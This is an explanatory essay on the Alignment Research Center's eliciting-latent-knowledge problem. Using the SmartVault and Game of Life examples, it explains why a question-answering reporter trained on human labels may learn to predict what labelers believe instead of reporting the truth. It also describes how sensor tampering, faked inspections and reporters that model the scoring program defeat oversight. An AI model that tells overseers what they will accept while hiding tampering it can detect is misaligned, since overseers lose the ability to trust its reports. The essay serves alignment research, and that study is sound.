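# Question-answering models that learn to predict their labelers instead of reporting the truth

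## Two ways a trained model can answer a question

Developers train many question-answering models on answers that people have written or approved. A model can do well in this training either by answering according to the facts or by predicting what those people would answer. The two methods give different answers only on questions that the people would get wrong. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, usually call a model that predicts people's answers a "human simulator". *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a December 2021 report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), introduced the name.

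A labeler is a person, or a process standing in for one, that supplies or approves the answers used in training. A label is one of those answers, whether or not it is true. The loss is the number that training is designed to lower. In question answering, it measures how far the model's answers are from the labels.

### The vault and the camera

ARC's running example is the SmartVault, an imaginary building that guards a diamond. It has a camera, other sensors and many actuators. The actuators can work together in ways too complicated for the owner to follow, so the owner hands the controls to an AI system. The main part of that system is a predictor, which works out what is happening and what the sensors will register. It takes in the footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries those actions out. People look at predicted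 footage and judge whether the diamond seems safe. Another model learns to imitate their judgments, and a search then goes through many action sequences to find one whose predicted footage would get a good judgment.

People judge an action sequence by its predicted footage. A sequence that nobody can follow might end with a fake diamond on the pedestal, or with a camera that no longer shows the room, and the predicted footage would still look fine. Christiano and colleagues grant that more cameras would help but do not want to depend on them, partly because a sufficiently sophisticated plan could defeat those too, and partly because the owner would be adding sensors indefinitely to protect the diamond from the vault's own control system.

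Yet the missing information ought to be somewhere in the predictor. If it correctly forecasts that a tampered camera will go on showing a diamond, something in its internal state must reflect the tampering. One might say that the predictor "knows" about the theft. Christiano and colleagues don't formally define knowledge, but they rely on three informal signs of it: the fact has observable effects, some feature of the model's computation tracks the fact, and this tracking lowers the model's loss. They also consider only clear cases, such as someone swapping the diamond for a fake and running off with it, and set aside borderline ones, such as someone replacing its carbon atoms one by one over many years.

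To get at this information, the developers add a reporter, a part of the model that they train to answer questions using the predictor's internal state. The reporter shares all the computation that the predictor uses to infer what is happening, but it outputs an answer in words instead of a video. The obvious way to train it is on easy scenes, in which a weak AI runs the vault, people can follow everything that happens, and any tampering is crude enough for them to spot. Labelers answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", and training adjusts the reporter until its answers match theirs. The owner hopes that it will then answer just as well about scenes that no labeler could follow.

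### One scene, two answers

Suppose a thief fixes a small screen in front of the camera, sets it to show the diamond on its pedestal, and leaves with the real one. The camera shows a diamond throughout. The predictor correctly predicts the video, and its state represents the thief, the screen and the diamond in the thief's bag. Somebody then asks the reporter whether the diamond is still there.

One possible reporter, the direct translator, looks up the parts of the predictor's state that bear on the question and converts them into human terms. The predictor may record what is at every point in space instead of having a variable for "the diamond's location". People use coarser categories, such as inside the vault, in a thief's bag, or out of the country. The direct translator finds the diamond among the points, checks which human category its location belongs to, and answers no, without giving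 the footage any special role.

The human simulator has access to the same state but uses very little of it. It extracts the early footage, the action sequence and the predicted later footage, which are what a labeler would have. It then predicts what a person would conclude from them. A person who watches a diamond sit undisturbed on a pedestal would conclude that it is there, so the simulator answers yes.

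Christiano and colleagues distinguish the direct translator, which gives what a person *should* believe, from the human simulator, which gives what the person *would* believe after seeing the video and the actions. "Should" is relative to the predictor, so if the thief's trick misleads the predictor too, the direct translator repeats the mistake. "Would" doesn't imply that the viewer is careless. Suppose the viewer thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a trick with a screen. The footage is the same with or without the trick, so watching it gives the viewer no reason to move from 99.9% confidence that the diamond is in place. If the trick was used, the viewer is wrong about the diamond despite reasoning correctly from the evidence.

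ARC's main version of the example assumes that the predictor and the labelers both reason with Bayes nets, which are networks where each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that feed into it. The direct translator computes the variables in the labelers' network from the variables in the predictor's network, while the human simulator copies over only the observations and then runs inference in the labelers' network.

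Christiano and colleagues also write both reporters out as short programs for a toy universe, John Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die by fixed rules. The predictor reasons about individual cells. The people in this universe see only totals of live cells over large blocks of the grid, and they describe their world in terms of objects, for instance a thing of size five that moves diagonally. Every question asks for the probability that a certain object is at a certain place at a certain time. Let p(w) be the probability that the predictor gives to a possible history w of the grid, and obs(w) what people would observe in that history. The two answers are then:

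direct translator = Σ p(w) × [1 if the object's cell pattern is at that place and time in w, otherwise 0]

human simulator = Σ p(w) × (the probability a person would give to the object's being there, after seeing obs(w))

Both sums use the same histories and weights but differ in the last factor, which is a fact about the history for the direct translator and a person's opinion of it for the human simulator. In the vault example, if the predictor gives 99% to the theft behind the screen and 1% to an undisturbed room, the direct translator calculates the probability that the diamond is in place as 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1, or 1%. The human simulator calculates it as 0.99 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.999, or 99.9%. Easy training scenes do not separate the two reporters because the last factors, and therefore the answers, agree when a competent viewer can tell from the observations what happened.

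Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that real networks are unlikely to be this tidy. They expect trained models to mix heuristics, correlations and methods nobody has thought of. They argue that the example is still useful because a training method meant to work however the model reasons should also work in a simple case, and because realistic models probably do something like this inference some of the time. This is a fair reason to test proposed methods on the example, but it isn't evidence that any existing model contains a human simulator, and they don't claim it is. The definition of the direct translator also has a gap. In the Game of Life, anyone can see which cell pattern corresponds to which object, but Christiano and colleagues have no general recipe for the functions that translate a predictor's variables into human ones, and no proof that such functions always exist.

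### Truth, label and score

When we say that training rewards "accurate" answers, "accurate" could mean any of three things. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, described the problem before ARC did, in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*. In his example, the designers want a system to learn what a strawberry is. One user puts a strawberry on a pedestal. Another, User2, sees it, classifies it and presses a button to mark a positive instance. The designers mean to point at the strawberry, but the system receives the button press, which is the last step in a causal chain that runs through User2's eyes and judgment. The data could be interpreted as being about any link in that chain.

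In the vault example, the true answer, the label and the answer that gets full marks can all be different. Suppose the question is "Where is the diamond?" and the permitted answers are "in the vault", "in a thief's bag" and "out of the country". The diamond is actually in the thief's bag. The labeler has watched the footage from the screen and writes "in the vault", which becomes the label. A bug then makes the scoring program read the wrong line of its answer file and give full marks to "out of the country".

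Training responds directly to only one of these, the score that the computer records. Normally the scoring program works and the score follows the label, so we can usually describe the loss as distance from the labels. If the labeler is also right, the label follows the truth. But these links depend on the labeler and the program working correctly, and a strategy can target the truth, the label or the recorded score. The direct translator reports the truth as far as the predictor has worked it out, while the human simulator reports the labeler's opinion. A reporter that modelled the scoring program, including its faults, would outscore both on this question. Christiano and colleagues quote Yudkowsky's view that the best possible classifier of the recorded button presses "will always pass through User2". If the labeler errs predictably, training favors such a classifier. If neither the labeler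 nor the program errs, all three standards produce the same scores, and we can't tell from the data which one the model has learned.

### Procedure and goal

A reporter can be a human simulator without wanting anything. The human simulator is a procedure that extracts the observations from the predictor's state, computes what a person would conclude from them and returns that conclusion. A spam filter fitted to users' clicks on a "report spam" button is a simpler example. If many users report a newsletter because they cannot be bothered to unsubscribe, the filter will classify the newsletter as spam. We can explain this without supposing that the filter wants to please users, because its developers fitted it to clicks and it learned to predict them.

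The same goes for words like "lie" and "honest". A human simulator that says the diamond is there when the pedestal is empty gives a false answer, even though the correct one is available in the state it draws on. For the diamond's owner this is as bad as a lie, but lying ordinarily involves an intention to deceive, and the definition of the human simulator doesn't include one. Christiano and colleagues ask about the diamond and the camera, which are objective matters in the outside world, so that nobody has to settle what the AI is "trying" to do before deciding whether its answer is wrong.

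A trained model might also have goals, which is a separate and serious possibility. It might search for whatever achieves some objective, and give labelers the answers they expect because doing so serves that objective. Christiano and colleagues discuss such models in an appendix on learned optimizers. They have very little idea how hard it would be to get correct answers from these models, and think most of the difficulty may lie there. On a given question, though, a model with such an objective and a plain human simulator can give the same answer. An answer that matches the labeler's mistaken opinion is therefore evidence about which procedure produced it, but rather weak evidence about the model's motive.

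Having no goal does not make the reporter safe to rely on, either. In the SmartVault, a search chooses the actions. If the search uses the reporter's answers to rule out bad plans, a human simulator will let through any plan that would fool a viewer.

### Where the names come from

The idea has had several names, which do not all mean quite the same thing. In the June essay *Inaccessible Information*, Christiano (2020) described a model that predicts what a woman called Alice will say next. Its developers can check the prediction by listening to her. The model may represent Alice's thoughts in detail to make the prediction, but the developers have no comparable way to check a statement about what she is thinking. Christiano called such information inaccessible. If the developers then train the model to answer "Is Alice actually happy?", it might learn to put its representation of her state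 of mind into words, or it might learn to work out which answer would sound most believable to the person who asked. Christiano called this second approach, choosing whatever answer will get the lowest loss, the "instrumental policy".

Christiano returned to this in blog posts in 2021, now considering a concrete training method in which developers train a model on questions that people can answer reliably and hope it also answers the rest well. He called the outcome they hope for the "intended policy", meaning a model that answers as well as it can from everything it has worked out, and contrasted it with the instrumental policy. In these posts, the instrumental policy's target is whatever the training process will record or reward, which is further along Yudkowsky's chain than the human simulator's target. The word "instrumental" also makes it sound as if the model has a purpose, although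 Christiano thought the idea made sense without any theory of optimizers. The December report's term, "human simulator", describes a computation without implying a purpose.

The mechanism also changed a little. In 2021 Christiano mostly assumed that the predictor already contained a good model of people, because it had to predict a world with people in it, and that the reporter reused that model. Christiano and colleagues dropped this assumption. Their human simulator can learn how people reason on its own, even if the predictor has never had to model people, and they regard this as the simpler and more general case. They credit *Look where I’m pointing, not at my finger* with essentially the same counterexample. By their account, Yudkowsky was more concerned with errors in the labels and with the labeler's presence inside the predictor's model of the world, while they were more concerned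 that a model of a person might be the easier thing to learn.

Some later readers have reasonably complained that the name "human simulator" is misleading, because it suggests a model that tries to impersonate people or look good to them. In the strict sense, a human simulator is a reporter that gives the answers a labeler would give after seeing the same observations, whatever reasoning it uses. It could reason from the footage in a thoroughly unhuman way, leave the rest of the predictor's state unread, and still miss the thief because the footage does not show one. Someone who searched a human simulator's internals for a recognisable imitation of human thought might therefore find nothing. Christiano and colleagues also use the term more loosely. In a footnote, they keep it for convenience when describing a reporter that draws the best available inferences from the best picture of the world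 that people could understand with AI assistance, though such a reporter would outperform any actual labeler.

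## Why both strategies fit the same training labels

Training can favor a direct translator over a human simulator, or the reverse, only if it includes questions that the two answer differently. If labelers answer every training question correctly, the two give the same answer to all of them, and more training of the same kind does not change this.

### What the loss rewards

Supervised training, or training on labeled inputs, often uses the logarithmic loss. If the reporter gives probability r to the label, its loss on that example is −log r, which is zero when it is certain of the label and grows as its confidence falls. Suppose labelers who watch a certain kind of blurry footage write "yes, the diamond is there" nine times in ten. A reporter that gives "yes" a probability of 90% will have an average loss of about 0.33 on this footage. One that gives "yes" 99% will average about 0.47, even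 if the predictor's state leaves no doubt that the diamond is there. The average loss is lowest when the reporter's probabilities equal p(label | input), the frequencies with which labelers give each answer to that input. The diamond's actual position affects the loss only by affecting what labelers write.

On scenes that labelers always get right, p(label | input) is 100% for the true answer, and both reporters give that answer. Their total losses can differ only on scenes where they disagree, and here there are none. Christiano and colleagues conclude that with error-free labels the two reporters have identical loss, and that it isn't obvious which of them training would find. *ELK Proposal*, a post that suggests a different architecture for the reporter, explains why no amount of correct labeling can count against the human simulator: it "exactly reproduces the labeling process".

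Both strategies fit the same labels most clearly when questions have a few fixed answers. Free-text answers complicate this, according to a discussion of *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*. Many strings can express the same correct answer, and a reporter trained to imitate has to pick the one the labeler would have written, which probably takes a fairly good understanding of how labelers think. Even a direct translator would then need a model of the labeler to choose its phrasing. Developers can remove most of this need by penalizing an answer only when it is unambiguously worse than an alternative, and I assume a loss of that kind in the rest of this section.

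### A thousand plain scenes

Suppose the training set has 1,000 scenes in which nobody has hidden anything from the camera. Both reporters answer all 1,000 correctly. The developers then start using the vault and collect another 1,000 scenes. In 950 of them, the footage again shows what happened. In the other 50, someone has removed the diamond and arranged for the camera to keep showing it. The direct translator is right about all 1,000 scenes, while the human simulator is wrong about those 50, which makes it 95% accurate overall and 0% accurate on the scenes for which the owner wanted a reporter.

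A test on fresh data would not necessarily expose the difference. If the developers ask the same labelers to label the second batch from the footage, the labelers will also write "yes" for the 50 thefts. Against these labels, the human simulator scores 1,000 and the direct translator 950, so the developers would have reason to discard the better reporter. A larger training set would not have helped either, because both reporters predict the labels of plain scenes equally well. Someone who starts out thinking the two reporters are equally likely should still think so after seeing a million such scenes.

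The 5% figure also assumes that the later scenes are an ordinary sample. In the SmartVault, a search picks plans for how good they look, which can change the proportions a great deal. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, a robber intends to take the diamond. The vault has a 1% chance of stopping the robber and a 1% chance of tampering with its sensors so that nothing seems to have happened. The diamond then appears safe in 2% of cases. If the search keeps only those cases, half of them are thefts, and a human simulator would approve them all.

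The direct translator's perfect score also depends on an assumption, namely that the predictor's state registers where the diamond is. *Is ELK enough?* explores plausible cases where this fails. The plan contains all the information needed to locate the diamond, but with some reasonable predictor architectures the answer to "Is the diamond in the vault?" would be "yes" wherever the diamond physically is.

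### Keeping only the confident answers

ARC's starting proposal is to train only on questions that people answer with confidence, which improves the labels but doesn't favor the direct translator over the simulator. The two reporters differ only on scenes that labelers get wrong. If the labeler of such a scene is unsure, the filter removes it. If the labeler is confident and mistaken, as the viewer of the thief's screen was, the scene stays in with a false label, which the simulator matches and the translator doesn't. On scenes that the labeler gets right, both reporters match the label. So as long as the labels are the labelers' own opinions, the direct translator can at best fit them as well as the simulator does, whichever scenes are chosen.

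*ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, an essay for general readers, says that if the list of answers contains no mistakes, the AI has no reason to prefer telling the truth to telling the questioner what the questioner thinks is true, and it will choose for "inscrutable AI reasons, or just flip a coin." The choice isn't necessarily random, though. Which function training finds depends on the learning method's preferences among functions that fit the labels equally well, such as a preference for simpler ones. These preferences may be strong, but they don't come from the labels.

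The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, from the contest for solutions it ran after publishing its report, describe two scenes with identical predicted footage. The diamond is safe in the first, but in the second someone has hacked the camera and stolen the diamond. The two reporters disagree about the second scene, so correct labels for such a pair would distinguish them. A viewer who has only the footage cannot supply these labels, so they have to come from someone who knows more.

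### Both reporters as procedures

ARC's Game of Life example illustrates how two different computations can fit one set of labels. In the game, a live cell with two or three live neighbors survives, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbors comes alive, and every other cell is dead at the next step. The predictor has learned these rules and discards any cell history that conflicts with the observations so far.

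People see one total for each block of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, and they have built a list of objects from these totals. An "A" has size four and stays still, a "D" has size five and moves diagonally, and an "E" has size thirteen and moves horizontally or vertically. People describe whatever confuses them as "active" or "stable", and they have noticed that active things emit a D on about 2% of steps. To find an object, the direct translator looks up the object's cell pattern and checks the predictor's cell histories for that pattern. The human simulator turns each cell history into block totals, works out which object histories could have produced those totals, and weights those object histories by how people expect objects to behave.

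Suppose a question asks where a D at (4, 10) at step 30 will be at step 34. A person would say (5, 11). The translator gives the same answer because it finds the five-cell pattern there, and the simulator does because it finds totals that a person would attribute to a D there. A training set could contain any number of such questions without distinguishing the translator from the simulator.

*Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, an earlier write-up from a week of work with Christiano, describes a case where the two strategies give different answers. The people in this version distinguish "still life", which doesn't change, from "soup", which changes unpredictably. They protect something important behind thick walls of still life. An adversary then converts a section of wall into soup that regulates its own cell counts, so every total stays the same. The translator reports soup,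 while the simulator reports an intact wall.

Christiano gave a general version of the contrast in 2021. Let a person's model of the world consist of possible histories s, a probability distribution P over them, and a function O that gives the observations each history would produce. For a question q and observations ω, the human simulator computes

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

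The inner expression is the set of probabilities that a person would reach by reasoning correctly from the observations, and Answer turns those probabilities into a reply in ordinary language. The AI has its own histories s′, its own distribution P′ and its own observation function O′. To answer in human terms it needs a correspondence c that converts its histories into human ones, and the intended computation is

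IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

The two strategies fit the training labels equally well if they give the same answer for every pair of q and ω in the training set. HumanAnswer contains neither c nor P′, so a reporter can compute it without relating the AI's concepts to human ones. The reporter needs the predictor only to fill in the part of ω that has not happened yet. HumanAnswer describes an idealized person who makes no errors of inference and is wrong only when the observations are misleading. Christiano did not think that people really reason this way.

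### Labels from people who know more

ARC looks for a training method that favors the truthful strategy, using a game between a "builder" and a "breaker". The builder proposes a method, and the breaker describes a predictor and a set of labelers for which it might fail. The builder says what the desired reporter would do in that case, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that training could find instead. The builder can then ask for details and try to show that the breaker's story is inconsistent or implausible, but needs a new method if this fails. To win, the breaker has to describe a model that understands the question and gives a plainly wrong answer despite having the right one available. Christiano and colleagues also exclude silly examples, such as a reporter that answers correctly unless the year is 2022 and then says "banana", because they expect ordinary training techniques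 to prevent them.

They use the game to test three proposals for better labels. In the simplest, a trusted person operates the vault by hand, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the scene. Suppose the camera has a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer thinks of 12, 90 and 17, finds no sign that anyone used them, and concludes that the camera is fine. The operator's label is "tampering", so a reporter that simulates the observer gets the answer wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

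The breaker replies with a reporter that reasons better than the observer. It still works from the footage and in human concepts, but it checks for all hundred vulnerabilities. Perfect inference would take an impossible amount of computation, so the breaker asks only for the best the reporter can manage. If the predictor correctly forecast that the footage would look normal, it must have identified the vulnerability, so the reporter should be able to identify it too. If the predictor missed the trick, the direct translator also gets the question wrong, so no training scene favors the translator any more. After training, though, the vault's AI might use a fact about transistors to corrupt the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless to people. No operator would have labeled such an attack, because none could have planned it. The improved simulator has no concept for it and reports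 that all is well.

I find this reply strong but not conclusive. An operator can quickly encrypt a text that an observer could not decrypt in any practical amount of time, so even a very good simulator would fail on some scenes. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge this, but answer that such a scene might defeat the direct translator too. The builder would need problems that are hard to solve from the footage but easy to solve from the predictor's state, and nobody has a general method for finding them.

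The next proposal is to teach the operator more. People extend their concepts by reading, experimenting and arguing, which Christiano and colleagues call "doing science", and AI assistants might greatly speed this up. Several schemes, including debate and iterated amplification, aim to keep the assistants trustworthy by breaking a hard task into pieces small enough for a person to judge. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that all of this works. The operator then understands the transistor attack, uses it and correctly labels the scenes that contain it, and a reporter limited to the old human concepts gets those scenes wrong.

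The breaker's counterexample here is that people and their assistants may need more computation than the predictor to reach the same knowledge. The predictor learns through gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters in small steps to lower the loss, while people and their assistants learn by making changes they understand. Christiano and colleagues compare a more powerful future version of AlphaFold, a model that predicts how proteins fold, with a model that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does. The explaining model could well take much more computation to train. They want a method that needs only a little more computation than training the predictor alone, since developers would otherwise be tempted to skip it. Within that limit, the assisted operator may not learn everything the predictor has learned. The bad reporter then reasons as well as it can within the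 best picture of the world that people could reach with that much computation. It fits every label the assisted operator can give, but misses attacks that depend on what only the predictor has learned. A builder could defeat this counterexample by showing that people can learn anything gradient descent can learn with a similar amount of computation, but nobody has shown that.

So the builder tries to give people the product of gradient descent directly. In *imitative generalization*, a speculative scheme, a system considers possible changes to the human picture of the world. It learns to predict what forecasts people with AI assistance would make after adopting each change, and searches for the change that leads to the best forecasts. People adopt that change, use it to operate the vault, and label the results. If the search is as efficient as ordinary training, gradient descent no longer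 has an advantage over science.

The risk now is ontology mismatch. The best forecasting model might not contain the concepts "diamond" and "robber", or it might keep the words but change what they refer to, which is worse if nobody notices. The builder hopes that the new picture will add facts about transistors and leave those concepts unchanged. People who had adopted a mismatched model could forecast the footage very well and still be unable to label whether the diamond is there. They would need the correspondence c, which the reporter was supposed to learn.

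Nobody knows how likely such a severe mismatch is. In the usual example, people think about solid objects while the AI thinks about atoms or fields, but Christiano and colleagues consider this kind of mismatch unlikely. They also mention an AI that forecasts society using principles about how ideas spread, without referring to what individual people want. They worry most about messy internal structures that a person would not recognize as concepts, and say that existing language models already contain much computation that nobody can interpret. Even when the AI's concepts correspond sensibly to people's, translating between them takes some care. Suppose the AI knows about viruses and people explain illness by "miasma". If ten guests fall ill after a party because they infected one another, the AI should probably say that miasma was present, because infection is the real phenomenon behind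 the pattern people use the word for. If someone poisoned the guests one by one, the AI should say there was no miasma, even though the pattern looks the same.

Christiano and colleagues think the third counterexample may not be final, because once people have the alien model they can study it, which may be much easier than discovering it. They imagine that the beings who simulate our universe give us the source code. Working out those rules ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years, but finding ourselves in a running copy might take only a few years, and the right correspondence might be obvious once someone found it. However, they have not explained how people would recognize the right correspondence for an arbitrary model. Until they do, the search for a reporter may still end in a human simulator.

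In each round, a reporter that matches the labeling process on the training scenes has as low a loss as any other. A better labeling process changes which reporter that is and reduces the number of later scenes the reporter gets wrong. Operators might correctly label 30 of the 50 tampered scenes, and operators with assistance might correctly label another 15. The last five would still look fine to everybody, and a search for plans that look fine would tend to find plans that lead to more scenes like these.

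The pattern persists even when the designers bring in no new labelers. *ELK Proposal* would make the AI do part of its forecasting inside a frozen imitation of a human mind, so that the AI benefits from putting accurate information there. A crude human simulator does badly in this design because it wastes the imitation's thinking time. But Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, pointed out that the AI could instead show the imitated person what several imaginary extra cameras would record. This is about as useful as a translation on training scenes, but it fails on tampering that would have fooled the imaginary cameras too.

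### What a worst-case argument can establish

Under the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) rules, a method fails once someone describes one coherent case, however improbable, in which it produces a bad reporter. A counterexample therefore proves that good performance on the labels does not by itself guarantee a direct translator. It does not show how often training would produce the human simulator. ARC received 197 proposals in its contest and awarded 32 prizes to those it judged to survive all the counterexamples it had listed by then. It also described further counterexamples to the prizewinning approaches. The contest did not measure a failure rate for trained models, because no one trained any.

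Some of the counterexamples also need stronger assumptions than others. When ordinary viewers provide the confident labels, the breaker needs only a reporter that reasons as a viewer would. When assisted operators provide them, the breaker also needs gradient descent to far outpace human understanding, and when the labelers are people with the best forecasting model, it also needs everyday concepts to break down. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible on its face that the simplest method will work, since the predictor already has to understand the scene and putting that understanding into words may be the most natural way to answer. They object to relying on it because a method that depends on AI systems being unable to outsmart people could stop working soon after they can, perhaps with little warning, and because testing a method on paper is much quicker than building it.

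That is a good reason for a research group to set a high standard, though the standard will also reject methods that would have worked on every model anyone was going to build. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists. *ELK Proposal* gives a more pessimistic estimate, a 90% chance that every simple design has a counterexample. Both estimates are about the research problem, and both could be right whether almost all trained reporters turned out to be direct translators or almost none did.

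### Labels from later events

Developers could perhaps avoid the problem by scoring answers against what later happens instead of asking people for labels. This works very well for some questions. If a model forecasts which side will win a chess game or whether a share will close above a certain price, the result soon becomes public, and the official record is more or less the fact in question. Developers can then score the forecast without understanding the game or the market, and a model that merely repeated what people expected would score worse than one that used everything it had inferred.

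The vault's owner could do something similar by sending an inspector to the pedestal after each scene. Suppose the training set now contains 950 plain scenes and 50 with hidden tampering, and the inspector correctly reports an empty pedestal in all 50. A reporter that predicts what a viewer of the footage would believe gets 950 right and the direct translator gets 1,000, so these labels distinguish the two strategies, which labels based on footage alone could not do. Christiano and colleagues agree that such labels would put developers in a better position.

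But a reporter that predicts what the *inspector* will write also gets 1,000. Its answers differ from the translator's when someone leaves a fake good enough to pass inspection. Christiano and colleagues treat a person visiting the vault as another sensor, and in their worst case the vault's AI incapacitates the visitor and writes the report itself. A reporter that had learned to predict inspection reports would correctly predict that this report would be reassuring.

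Superhuman accuracy against labels made later doesn't prove that a model is a direct translator. In *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, people answer questions such as "Will there be a glider here in 20 frames?" after the 20 frames have passed. To match these labels in advance, a model has to forecast better than any person, and the write-up assumes that it learns the true rules of the universe. It can then run the cells forward, compute the totals that people will see, and give the answer that people will infer from them. Its answers fit the labels perfectly because the labelers relied on the same totals. But it will still answer that self-regulating soup is a solid wall, because people who see only the totals would make that mistake.

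Waiting also has a practical drawback, because someone has to carry out a plan before its outcome can supply a label, and the SmartVault's search is supposed to reject bad plans without trying them. The owner might accept losing a few diamonds to get training data. But Christiano and colleagues are concerned with plans that would do irreversible damage, and for those the label would come too late.

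Whether outcome labels help therefore depends on how the question relates to the record used to settle it. The footage at noon settles "Will the camera show a diamond at noon?" and cannot be wrong, because the question is about the footage itself. "Will there be a diamond on the pedestal at noon?" can be settled only through footage, an inspection or some other trace, so if a thief takes the diamond but leaves every trace as it would have been had the diamond stayed, the label will still be "yes".

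## Which strategy training would select when both fit

If the labelers make no mistakes, the direct translator and the human simulator have the same loss. Which one training finds then depends on the learning method's inductive bias, meaning its tendency to pick one function over another when both fit the data equally well. Researchers most often discuss a bias toward simple functions. Whether this bias favors the translator or the simulator depends on what the predictor already contains and how far its concepts are from human ones.

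### The case for translation

The predictor has already computed where the diamond is, so a translator only has to find this information and put it into words. A simulator needs a whole model of how a person thinks about vaults and thieves, and a way to reason with it. Christiano and colleagues therefore find it intuitive that translation is simpler. The translator has to represent how the predictor encodes each human concept, but it can leave out how those concepts relate to one another.

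The translator's advantage looks even larger if developers train a separate reporter for each question. A translator that only answers "Is there a diamond on the pedestal?" needs the encoding of just a few concepts. A simulator still needs nearly everything the person knows, because any of it might affect what the person concludes from the video.

### Counting in bits

Earlier in 2021, Christiano had given an example with the opposite result. He measured simplicity by description length, the number of bits in the shortest program that computes a function. A bit is one yes-or-no choice, so an n-bit program is one of 2ⁿ possibilities. A learner that prefers short programs can give a function of length L a starting weight proportional to 2⁻ᴸ, so each additional bit halves the weight.

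In the example, both strategies need a model of the world that takes a trillion bits. Christiano supposed that predicting labelers' answers would then take another 1,000 bits, while translating the model's knowledge into language would take another 10,000. The difference is only about nine billionths of the total length, but the shared trillion bits cancel out, so the simulator starts with 2⁹⁰⁰⁰ times the translator's weight. Even a ten-bit difference would favor the simulator by 1,024 to 1, and no number of error-free labels would change the ratio.

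The simulator needs so little specification here because the model's representation of the world includes the labelers, who at some point enter answers into a training set. If the model can forecast this as it forecasts everything else, the simulator only has to specify which forecast event to read out, namely "what gets written in the training set". The translator has to specify how words relate to the model's internal variables, and the meaning of natural language contains much detail that no short rule generates. Christiano regarded some of this information as redundant, since the model already represents people who use the language correctly. He designed a training scheme with two answering heads to recover the redundant bits.

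All these numbers are assumptions that Christiano chose to make the argument concrete. If the model's knowledge of people were scattered through the network, with no convenient place to read a labeler's answer, pointing to that answer might take 20,000 bits. The same calculation would then favor translation by 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 1. His original example shows how a preference for simplicity could select the simulator even though translation seems to require less work.

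### Reusing a model of people or building one

The 1,000-bit figure assumes that the reporter reuses the predictor's model of people. Christiano and colleagues think this is almost inevitable if developers train the predictor and the reporter together. A reporter could also build its own model of people by learning from the labels how labelers reason. That would take more bits than pointing to an existing model, but the number would depend only on how complicated human reasoning is and would not grow with the predictor.

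Christiano and colleagues consider a simulator built from scratch harder to prevent than one that reuses what the predictor knows about people. Even if developers block that reuse, the reporter can still learn to imitate labelers by itself, and this may still be simpler than translating. Preventing this requires a method that relies on something other than simplicity. Such a method would probably also work against the simulator that reuses the predictor's knowledge, because the two simulators are otherwise much alike.

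This is a sensible priority for researchers who want a method that always works, but reuse seems more important for predicting what will happen in an actual language model. Such a model learns to predict human writing before anyone trains it to answer questions, so it already has much of what it would need to simulate a labeler.

### Penalizing complexity

Developers can try to change the bias by adding a penalty for some feature of the reporter that they expect simulators to have. Training then minimizes

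question-answering loss + λ × penalty

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. With error-free labels, the reporter with the lower penalty has the lower total. Christiano and colleagues examine five such penalties, beginning with one on the reporter's complexity. Familiar techniques such as weight decay, which keeps a network's parameters small, and early stopping, which ends training before the fit is perfect, may already have roughly this effect.

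A complexity penalty can favor the translator when the predictor is fairly small. But the simulator's description has a fixed length, while the translator's can grow with the distance between the predictor's concepts and human ones. Suppose the question is how many people are in the room. If the predictor represents rigid bodies, the translator must identify which arrangements of rigid bodies are people. If it represents molecules, atoms or fields, the translation may need more and more steps. At some point the translator becomes longer than a complete model of the labeler, even for this one question.

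In the Game of Life example, a translator has to store the cell pattern of every object it can report, so the length of its description grows in proportion to the number of cells in an object, which could be a million. The people in that universe know the object only by its total size and movement, so a description of how they reason grows much more slowly. With large enough objects, describing the people's reasoning takes fewer bits than describing the objects they are talking about. Christiano and colleagues admit that the physics version isn't realistic and can't go on indefinitely. They think that other mismatches might have the same effect, and that translation could already be quite complex for existing networks, whose internal workings are hard to interpret.

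### Penalizing computation

A penalty on running time may favor the translator for a different reason. To answer even one question, the simulator has to work out everything relevant that a person would infer from the video, while the translator looks up a result in the predictor. But if the predictor has ten trillion variables, the translator may have to examine so many of them that the lookup could take longer than human-style inference.

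The translator can partly overcome this because it can use inferences that the predictor has already made, while the simulator must make its own. This helps only if the training questions require a lot of computation from the simulator but not from the translator, and encrypted text, as before, may be too hard for both reporters. Christiano and colleagues think this counterexample leaves much more hope than their earlier ones, and they don't rule out a clever dataset that would give translation a lasting speed advantage.

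Another penalty depends on when the predictor computes the information that the reporter reads. The predictor works out the diamond's location and the thief's movements first, and the predicted video last. Developers could penalize the reporter for all the computation needed to produce the values it reads, plus any computation it does itself. Without the second part, the reporter could read only the predictor's inputs and redo the rest without penalty. Suppose the thief's fake screen rips in full view some time after the theft. A translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft, but a simulator has to wait until the predictor has worked out the rip, because the viewer's opinion depends on it.

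But sometimes the predictor works out what a viewer will believe before it works out what is true. For example, a careful robber might first make the camera permanently show an undisturbed diamond, then steal the diamond only if nobody can detect the tampering. Once the tampering succeeds, the viewer will certainly believe that the diamond is safe, although the robber has not yet touched it. A reporter under pressure to finish early can save time by stopping when it finds a convincing argument that either the diamond will stay or the viewer will think it has stayed. If this shortcut ever saves time on the training scenes, training may select it, and the reporter will then call the diamond safe just before the robber takes it.

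### Penalizing reporters that fit many predictors

A translator is specific to one predictor. For example, it might detect a diamond by checking whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, a check that would produce gibberish with a different predictor. A simulator reads only the variables that encode the video, so it will work with any predictor that encodes video the same way. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalizing a reporter in proportion to the logarithm of the number of predictors with which it gives plausible answers.

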